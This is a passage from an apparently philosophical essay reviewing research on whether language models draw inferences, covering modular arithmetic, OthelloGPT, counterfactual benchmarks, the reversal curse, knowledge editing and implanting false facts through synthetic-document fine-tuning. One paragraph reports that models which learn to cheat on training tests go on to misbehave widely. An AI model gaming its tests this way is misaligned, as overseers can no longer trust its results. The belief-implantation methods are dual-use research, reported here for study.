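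The same method shows when the rotations replaced the memorised answers. During the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies did little harm to the answers on the training sums, because the network had memorised them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, though the network still did badly on unseen sums. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The training procedure kept pushing the weights towards zero, which favoured the rotations because they needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without this pressure or something like it, the network never became accurate on unseen sums. Its answers to the training sums were perfect throughout, so checking only those would not have revealed the change.

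The network still probably doesn't have the concept of a number. It can't infer that 17 is odd or that 17 is less than 25, and it does nothing further with the answers it produces. A system can therefore be causally systematic even if its states have hardly any inferential role.

Later work on similar networks shows how easy it is to miss a single rule. When researchers trained networks to multiply modulo a prime, they found every frequency in use instead of a few, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were looking at the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, adding 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged in this order, a few frequencies are enough, and the network turns out to multiply by adding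 exponents. But a finding about one network may not hold for another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums.

### A shortcut that survived

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, gave a network a task closer to reasoning from premises. The network reads a 17-line program. Each line except the last sets a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last asks for one variable's value. A shorter program might run *d* = 3, *a* = 5, *m* = *a*, *r* = *d*, *t* = *m*, and then ask for *t*. The answer is 5, because *t* gets its value from *m*, which gets its value from *a*. The lines setting *d* and *r* are distractors. The chains of assignments had up to four steps. The researchers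 trained the network on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12 percent right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because it learned to copy the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program, but in the short example it gives the wrong answer, 3. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9 percent, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was.

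To find out how the finished network did this, Wu and colleagues ran each program twice, changing the digit at the start of the chain the second time. In the example, *a* = 5 would become *a* = 8. They then copied one internal state from the second run into the first. If the output changed from 5 to 8, that state was carrying the digit. By repeating this at different layers and tokens, they followed the digit from one assignment to the next and on to the answer. They also found a small part of the network's state that encoded digits, and swapping only that part had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time.

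One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, helped with both the second and third steps of a chain. One would expect this reuse from a general method for following chains rather than a separate trick for each length. The account is incomplete, however, because the researchers lost track of the digit after the second assignment in the four-step programs.

The network also kept its old shortcut. When the answer is on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the finished network usually still sends the digit straight to the end in its earliest layers. It relies on the general method when the shortcut would fail. The network can therefore reach correct answers in different ways on two programs that call for the same reasoning, and a score of 99.9 percent doesn't show this. A researcher who tested only programs with the answer on the first line could reasonably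 report that the network doesn't follow chains.

### Many small rules for Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns putting discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. In another run, the researchers left out every game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all the possibilities, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, which remembering games can't explain.

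The network keeps track of the board. At the layer where it did best, a flexible probe misread only 1.7 percent of the squares, while simpler probes got more than 20 percent wrong. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that simple probes later passed 99 percent accuracy, once researchers used them to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white.

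Li and colleagues then changed the network's internal state until their probe indicated a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. The network's choice of moves therefore depends on its internal representation of the board, even in positions that cannot have appeared in its training games.

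However, the way it works out the board and the legal moves looks much less tidy. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only those particular squares and doesn't depend on whose discs are on them, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

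Singh and colleagues found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal. To test whether such neurons affect the network's predictions, the researchers switched off the ones that respond to one pattern on one square. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its previous value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern. Where a different pattern made the same move legal, the drop was that large in only 0.76 percent of positions. The local rules do affect the moves, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction. Singh and colleagues add that some circuits track changes of colour over the whole board and don't fit local rules.

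### Could enough small rules make a concept?

A set of local rules can determine exactly which moves are legal in Othello. A move is legal if a line from its square crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. There are 960 such lines from the sixty squares where players can move. A network that had one rule for each line and represented the board accurately would identify the legal moves in every position, as would a person who had grasped the general idea of trapping discs.

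A ten-by-ten board would show the difference. A child who knows how to trap discs can play on it immediately, but the 960 rules don't apply to the new squares. Still, finding many local rules in a network doesn't prove that it lacks a general one. The network has to evaluate all sixty squares at once, so even a general rule might need sixty copies of the same check. The work on multiplication also showed that a single rule can look disorganized to researchers who describe the network in the wrong terms.

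Requiring a single cause behind every use of a concept would be too strict. A woman may remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8, and nobody denies that she knows what multiplication is. Inferentialists also define a concept by its inferences, without saying what machinery must carry them out. But if the machinery did not matter at all, the Aunt Bertha machine would have every concept its programmers had.

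Unlike the Aunt Bertha machine, the Othello network has local rules that share a state for the board. Many rules help determine the state for a square such as E6, and many others use it. If a researcher changes that state, the moves that depend on E6 also change, whichever rule had set it. In the Aunt Bertha machine, "It is copper" occurs in countless recorded conversations, and changing one does not change the others. A large collection of local rules could plausibly amount to a concept if they work together through a shared state, as they do in the Othello network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the network to have an internal model of the board, which seems right. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also credits it with a model of the game's rules, but the evidence for that is weaker.

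The collection also has to be good enough. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its most probable move. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 percent near the end. They also describe earlier results for a version trained on championship games. That network would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Its predictions for a position depended partly on how the players had reached it, which does not affect which moves are legal in Othello.

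### From small networks to large ones

These experiments refute the claim that a network trained to predict the next token can learn only a list of separate associations. Their implications for a model trained on much of the web are less clear. Nanda and colleagues warn that large models use many more circuits on much harder tasks, and that their own analysis required a lot of manual work.

The tasks also differed from ordinary reasoning in that no extra premise could overturn a correct answer. A sum modulo 113 has no exceptions, and additional lines in the programs are only distractions. A network can therefore master these tasks without learning anything like the difference between a copper wire and a heap of oxidised copper powder. Success shows that the network has a general method, but not that it can tell when new information makes a good inference fail.

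Larger models show some signs of similar mechanisms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But these models were trained specifically on the game, so the result is weak evidence about what they learn from ordinary text. Wu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from interventions in models trained on ordinary text. In every sufficiently large model from two families, researchers found internal labels that tie things to their properties, and the models used these labels in the same way across different tasks.

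The surviving shortcut may be the best guide to what to expect from large models, which might store some answers and infer others. People write about copper and electricity far more often than they write about the metal indium. A large model might produce the answer that copper conducts from a stored association, and the answer that indium conducts from having classified indium as a metal. Both answers would be right, but only the one about indium would be an inference.

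## Changing a premise in the prompt: tests of counterfactual robustness

A researcher can look for stored answers without examining the model's internals. She keeps the form of a problem, changes one assumption and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, anyone who answers 83 to the sum 36 + 47 is assuming base ten, where the left-hand digit counts tens. In base nine, the left-hand digit counts nines, and there is no digit 9.

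| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 6 + 7 = thirteen | 6 + 7 = thirteen |
| Write the remainder and carry | one ten and 3: write 3, carry 1 | one nine and 4: write 4, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits and the carry | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |
| Answer | 83 | 84 |

The method of addition is the same in base ten and base nine. A model that has learned how to carry should manage both, while a model that has only stored common sums will give the base-ten answer in both. Sums that involve no carrying are useless for this test because their answers are the same in either base. For example, 23 + 45 is 68 in both. About a quarter of all additions of two-digit numbers in base nine are like this.

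### Base nine and rearranged chess

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got every problem right in base ten but only 23.4 percent right in base nine. Telling it to think step by step raised the base-nine score to 38.6 percent.

To check whether GPT-4 had overlooked the words "base nine", the researchers also asked the models which number comes after a given one. In base nine, 20 comes after 18, and GPT-4 got such questions right 90 percent of the time. So it had usually registered the new assumption but still couldn't add under it.

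GPT-4 did better in bases eight and sixteen than in nine and eleven, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. People use eight and sixteen more, especially in computing, so GPT-4's accuracy seems to have depended on how often each base appeared in its training data. Chess showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 judged whether a four-move opening was legal with 87.8 percent accuracy. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6 percent, barely better than chance, though it could always identify the pieces' new positions.

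Wu and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. On most of their eleven tasks, the models beat chance even under the changed rules, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the changed one. After seeing sixteen worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4 percent of the base-nine sums right. Sixteen examples are too few to supply the answers to the rest, so by then GPT-4 must have been using some method.

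### Five small kiwis

In base nine, GPT-4 failed to change its answer when it should have. A model can also change its answer for no good reason.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for both. They turned a hundred word problems from a popular collection of school mathematics into templates, then filled in each one with new names and numbers fifty times. In other versions they added clauses that affect the answer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In the longer version, the price also drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25 percent discount, so an hour costs $18.

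Another test adds clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

This table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
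|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned)** | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| **o1-preview** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. The column for new names and numbers is weak support for this. The better models lost almost no accuracy, and the researchers concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer. The last column is stronger evidence. An inference's range of robustness is the set of additions under which it stays good, and the models treated this range as too narrow, as if the size of a kiwi affected how many there were.

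A single accuracy score can hide which mistake a model tends to make. A program that ignored every added clause would count the kiwis correctly but overcharge the caller, while one that used every number in its arithmetic would charge the caller correctly but miscount the kiwis. o1-preview handled relevant clauses nearly as well as the original problems, so its main weakness was reacting to irrelevant ones.

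Other tests isolate a model's failure to update its answer when the question changes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* describes one, from its 2026 set of consistency tests, in which a program rewrites a multiple-choice question just enough to make all the old options wrong, then adds "None of the above". If "What is 10 percent of 50?" becomes "What is 10 percent of 90?", a model that still picks 5 has answered the original question from memory.

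Every number in a school problem usually matters, so a pupil who reads about five small kiwis could reasonably suppose that the teacher wants them left out. That might excuse o1-mini's answer, but it doesn't excuse all the mistakes. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, which is the total at last year's prices.

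### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

A researcher can also ask a model to use a concept it has just defined. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this sort of failure after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

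They begin with the question of why exams work on people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly in the same way. People misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways, so a few questions are enough to find out. To make this exact, let an interpretation *f* of a concept assign 1 to each string of text that uses the concept correctly and 0 to each one that doesn't. Call the right interpretation *f\**, and let *H* be the set of all the interpretations that a human being might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *H*,

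if *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

A person who gets the keystone right therefore understands the concept. The same follows for a model only if its possible misunderstandings also belong to *H*. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but gets some other question about the concept wrong.

The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and used each concept's definition as its keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify possible examples, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. They report potemkin rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing.

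The 0.55 means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. A model that guessed would misclassify half, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the rates for producing and editing, so the models failed at about 40 percent of those tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the results, but it wrongly halves all the rates to undo it.

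The post's better objection is that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The formal account rules this out by assuming that a definition is a keystone, and that assumption looks false. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite research on people who can correctly state how to tell even numbers from odd ones. These people often mistake 798 for an odd number, and many who get it right still say it is "less even" than 400. The models may make such mistakes much more often than people do, but we can't tell how much more often without a human score.

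Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this. They tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. The models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. They also judge that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they base this on inspecting the mistakes, not on testing people.

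In another of their tests, which needs no comparison with people, a model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then has to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2 percent. But in a related test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini's grades were wrong or conflicted with its answers about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o's. Extra reasoning evidently helps with some kinds of incoherence more than others.

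On the inferentialist view, stating a concept's definition is only one of the many things involved in grasping it. Someone who can define a haiku but accepts any three short lines as one has missed most of what follows from calling a poem a haiku. A model that applies a concept correctly 60 or 70 percent of the time has grasped some of the concept's role, though its ability to state the definition would have suggested that it had grasped all of it.

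### Right once and right every time

Newer models rarely fail such easy tasks on any one attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

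Random slips alone would account for some of that drop. A model with a 3 percent chance of a slip on each attempt would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97^4 ≈ 0.89), even if the variants made no difference. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had learned the wrong rule, or that changing a detail confused them. It still matters to anyone who relies on a model to do the same simple task correctly many times.

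The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because each family was developed from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts the mugs has made a mistake in what Sellars called language entry, the step from perception into language, but it may still reason correctly from the wrong number. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

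The results are encouraging about how models handle text, but they provide little evidence about defeaters. Thirty-two of the questions are like the base-nine sums, in which a model has to follow a rule for symbols and ignore what they usually mean. Only eight are about causes and hypothetical changes.

### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan come closer to testing everyday inferences with defeaters. One of their problems reads "The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", and the choices are "warmer" and "colder". In another version the soup is on the table, so "warmer" no longer follows, although the word "stove" still suggests it. A model that relied on keywords, like the one that reacted to "lost" in the example of Tibbles the cat, would get the first version right and the second wrong.

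The researchers gave problems of this kind to 142 people and 46 models. Each problem had two choices, so guessing would give 50 percent. People averaged 71 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent. Most people and models answered correctly when the soup was on the stove, but many people and many models got it wrong when it was on the table. People knew that a wagon moves if Ali pushes on it from behind, but tended to say that it also moves when Ali is sitting in it.

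Defeaters, small changes that prevent an action's usual result, caused trouble more generally. People were right 88 percent of the time without a defeater and 70 percent of the time with one. Gemma 4 12B, a small model whose pattern of errors was the most like people's, strongly preferred the correct answer without a defeater and had no clear preference with one.

These two versions test only a small part of the inference's range of robustness. A fuller test, like the one for Tibbles, would also include versions in which the soup is on a stove with a table beside it, or on the stove during a power cut.

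### People are inconsistent too

We wouldn't conclude from the soup problem that the people who chose "warmer" don't know what a stove does. They weren't just careless, either, because in a second experiment with 70 people, Studdiford and Lupyan found that those who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and would even defend their answer. If many adults who have the concept of a stove fail a test, then a model's failing it can't show that the model lacks the concept. Critics who cite a few odd mistakes as proof that models don't reason should first give the same problems to people.

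Wu and colleagues suggest that people could work under unfamiliar rules, such as those of base nine, if they had enough time to reason and revise. On this view, a person's mistakes are failures of performance and leave the underlying competence intact. Millière and Buckner apply the same distinction to models, since a model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or succeed by exploiting a superficial cue. GPT-4's score in base nine more than doubled when it was given sixteen examples. If we excuse people's mistakes because they would do better with time and help, we should count it in a model's favour when it does better with them too.

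Comparison with human error excuses a model only if it makes the same sort of mistakes as people, at the same rate, and the models that misapplied their own definitions may not meet either condition. The response to correction also matters. Most people who have answered 83 in base nine will see the problem once reminded to carry nines, and will then get the next sum right. A model that accepts the correction but repeats the mistake in the next sum has not understood the correction.

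We also shouldn't want models simply to be more consistent than people. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who were asked the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73 percent of the time. Most of the models did so more often, and one of them, Scout, did so 93 percent of the time. But Scout also gave contradictory answers to opposing statements in about 21 percent of cases, more often than people did.

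### What a perfect score leaves open

A model with a large enough collection of associations could get every problem on a finite test right, as Block's lookup machine could pass an hour's conversation. Researchers can make this much less likely by choosing new questions at random from a very large supply. If a model answers 300 of them without a mistake, its error rate over the whole supply is probably below 1 percent, because a model that failed 1 percent of the time would answer all 300 correctly with a probability of only 0.99^300, or about 0.05. That would be good evidence of robustness for questions of that kind, but not for other kinds, and it wouldn't show how the model found its answers.

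Predictions can be right even when the rule behind them is wrong. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (a small, unfinished study from 2026) tested AI systems in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. With an altered law of drag, the force that slows motion through air or water, all five runs made predictions accurate enough to pass, but only one found the correct exponent in the law. With an altered law of gravity, four of five runs found roughly the right exponent, but only one predicted the motion well over a long period.

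Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that the best Earth-centred models of astronomy predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures. They take lasting success in prediction as a sign, though not proof, that a model has captured something about what would happen in other circumstances. Kepler's Sun-centred model also implies that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Observing Venus's phases was therefore more informative than measuring its position again, just as an addition problem that requires carrying is more informative than one that doesn't.

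Even a well-chosen problem can't test dependence, though. If the answer switches from "warmer" to "colder" when the soup is on the table, the model may have inferred that no heat is reaching the soup, or it may have produced "colder" directly from the words "soup" and "table", without representing anything about heat.

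## Teaching a model one new fact: which conclusions follow

On the inferentialist view, a large part of understanding a claim is drawing conclusions from it. A man who hears that his sister has moved from Leeds to Lisbon will stop expecting her at Sunday lunch, and he will guess that she now pays in euros and has warmer winters. If claims have inferential roles for a language model too, then training it to accept a new claim should change its answers to questions that the training did not cover.

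Drawing conclusions from a fact learned in training requires more of a model than responding to a changed premise in the prompt. The premise is already in the model's input, but the model has to retrieve the fact from its weights before it can conclude anything from it.

### The director nobody could name

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of texts. The name always came before the description for some people and after it for others. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings. The training texts also included facts about a third group of people in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts can be turned around.

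The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest version of GPT-3. For the last column, the researchers skipped the training and put the fact in the prompt.

| Order of the fact | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name first** | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| **Description first** | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

After training on thirty statements that Daphne Barrington directed a film, the model could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller models and a larger set of facts produced the same result. Something similar seems to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify him as her son. When Berglund and colleagues tested it on other celebrities, it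 named the parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries.

The last column shows that GPT-3 could already infer "The director is Daphne" from "Daphne is the director", but it had no way to get from the film's title to the fact it had stored. People have mild trouble of this kind too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, for example, but Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people do as badly as the models did.

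They suggest the cause lies in how training adjusts the weights. When the model reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of", the adjustment makes the title more probable given the name. Nothing in that step rewards the model for making the name more probable given the title. Later results fit this explanation. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, does not have the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data can be enough to overcome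 the problem, even for a transformer with one layer.

A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single fact that it uses both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had been trained successfully to answer in both directions. They found little sign of a shared representation, and their measurements suggest that the models store the two directions separately. Similarly, a librarian with separate card indexes for directors and films can answer questions in both directions, but if she corrects a card in one index, the other will still be wrong.

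A model also should not reverse every sentence it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence is not always a valid inference. For example, copper is a metal, but someone who asks for the name of a metal need not mean copper.

### Moving the Louvre to London

Instead of training a model on new text, researchers can alter the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. One popular method, called ROME, works roughly as follows. Suppose that when the model reads "the Louvre", a vector *k* reaches a certain layer. The layer multiplies *k* by its weights *W* to produce a vector *v*, which leads later layers to "Paris". The editor finds a vector *v\** that would lead them to "London", picks a vector *u* whose product with *k* is 1, and replaces *W* with

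*W* + (*v\** − *v*)*u*ᵀ.

Given *k*, the layer now produces *v* + (*v\** − *v*), which is *v\**. For any other input *x*, the output shifts by (*u*ᵀ*x*)(*v\** − *v*), so it doesn't change if *u*ᵀ*x* is zero.

The formula gives some idea of which other answers will change. "The Musée du Louvre" probably produces a vector much like *k*, so the model should place it in London too. The model's answer about which city the *Mona Lisa* hangs in will change only if the model produces something like *k* at this layer while working out the answer. An answer about an unrelated fact may also change if that fact's vector happens to overlap with *u*. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes unintended changes of this kind, in facts related to the edited one only by how the model represents them.

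*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces six tests for such consequences. It mentions an earlier benchmark that moves the Louvre to Rome, but Rome is in the same time zone as Paris, so that edit can't be tested with a question about the time zone. The questions below therefore apply five of the six tests to a move to London, which is an hour behind Paris. The last column gives the paper's results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after edits with the ROME editing method. These results are averages over many edits and are not specific to the Louvre.

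| What the test checks | Question | Answer after the edit | Correct on tests of this kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same thing | Which city is the Musée du Louvre in? | London | at least 86.8 |
| A logical consequence | Which country is the Louvre in? | United Kingdom | 26.5 |
| The edit, then a second fact | What is the time zone of the Louvre's city? | Greenwich Mean Time | 37.9 |
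| A second fact, then the edit | Which city is the *Mona Lisa*'s museum in? | London | 37.7 |
| A fact that should stay the same | When did the Louvre open as a museum? | 1793 | 37.6 |

The sixth test covers questions with several right answers. If an editor adds a new brother for the singer Prince, the model should still list his sister among his siblings.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Across larger models and other editing methods, average scores ranged from 38 to 66 percent. The edits carried over to other names for the same thing but often not to other conclusions. Facts about famous things were especially hard to change consistently. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8 percent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but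 only 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

When an edited model got a consequence wrong, it usually hadn't kept its old answer. In samples of failures after ROME edits, three models kept the old answer only 20 to 27 percent of the time. Otherwise they declined to answer or wrote something wrong or irrelevant. If a model did keep "Central European Time" for the Louvre, that would suggest that even before the edit it had linked the museum directly to a time zone, and had never worked out the time zone from the city.

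Cohen and colleagues got the best results with the simplest method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With LLaMA, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME. As in the reversal experiments, the model could draw conclusions from a sentence in the prompt that it could not draw from a change to its weights.

These edits are a rather unfair test of inference, though. The man in Leeds learned about his sister's move from someone he trusts, and could ask when and why she went. The editor changes one association in the model without giving it any reason for the change. It also isn't clear which conclusions should follow from the edit. If workmen moved the Louvre to London last year, it was still in Paris during the French Revolution, but if it has always been in London, much of French history has to change.

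### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models much more information about each false fact. They wrote an account of a world in which the fact was true, with background, supporting reasons and possible implications. A language model turned this account into tens of thousands of textbook passages, news articles and other documents. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

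The researchers measured how deeply the model had taken in a false fact. To test generality, they asked it for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. To test internal representation, they used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones.

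The trained model did well on all three measures for most of the facts. It used the higher temperature in its code and usually defended it when challenged. Giving a different model up to about 1,200 tokens to reconsider made hardly any difference. A model given only a persuasive prompt also used the false fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct edits to the weights did badly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept any fact stated in a prompt, but these models still abandoned those facts under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

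How firmly the model learned a new fact depended on what it had already learned. It learned invented events from after its original training most firmly, followed by false but conceivable earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. Subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, also survived most challenges. It learned blatant falsehoods least firmly. A model trained to treat gravity as weakening with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube in physics problems, and the false law also affected its estimate about finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false.

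The probes showed a similar pattern. An ordinary probe classified most of the false facts as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe, whose training data included other implanted facts, both true and false. It classified all the invented recent events and three of the five earlier ones as true, but the less plausible facts as false. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those facts, because the probe may have detected something else, such as the many words for surprise in the artificial documents.

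The evidence for generality is hard to interpret because the model may have read about some of the consequences that it later seemed to infer. The documents were based on accounts that included implications of each fact. If the documents on cakes discussed the wear on very hot ovens, for example, then a high estimate of maintenance costs is weaker evidence that the model inferred this consequence itself. The researchers found that variety among the documents was a main reason the training worked so well, but this could be because variety helped the model infer consequences or because it exposed the model to more of them.

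Models that learn to cheat on the tests used in their training can start to misbehave much more widely. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained models on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, hoping that this would keep the models from generalizing from cheating to other misbehavior. The models did describe cheating favorably, but they still misbehaved widely once they had learned to cheat. The documents influenced later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an old one.

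### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of sentences giving the distance or direction from "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The new fact was that City 50337 is Paris, but none of the training sentences stated it. The distance to Sydney, 16,900 kilometres, puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third is usually enough to tell which is right.

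Across five hidden cities, the model named the right one 56 percent of the time when asked directly. It also gave a 57 percent probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It did both without writing out any reasoning or seeing any distances in the prompt. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained the model on individual input-output pairs from unnamed functions, such as one that turns 19 into 6. The model could often write down the rule (here, divide by three and round down) and could also work backwards from an output to an input.

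The model did not need the fact in the prompt here, and it did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples there instead of training on them. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the reversal problem because it could already invert simple functions. Perhaps something similar happened with the cities. The easiest way to predict distances from City 50337 may be to give that name a representation like the one for Paris, and the model would then apply much of what it had learned about Paris, including the food, to the new name. The researchers did not examine the model's internals to check this.

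If this is right, the model did not work through the geometry as a navigator would, but the new name still acquired a role in inference that no training sentence had stated. The ability was unreliable, and when the model had to apply one newly learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

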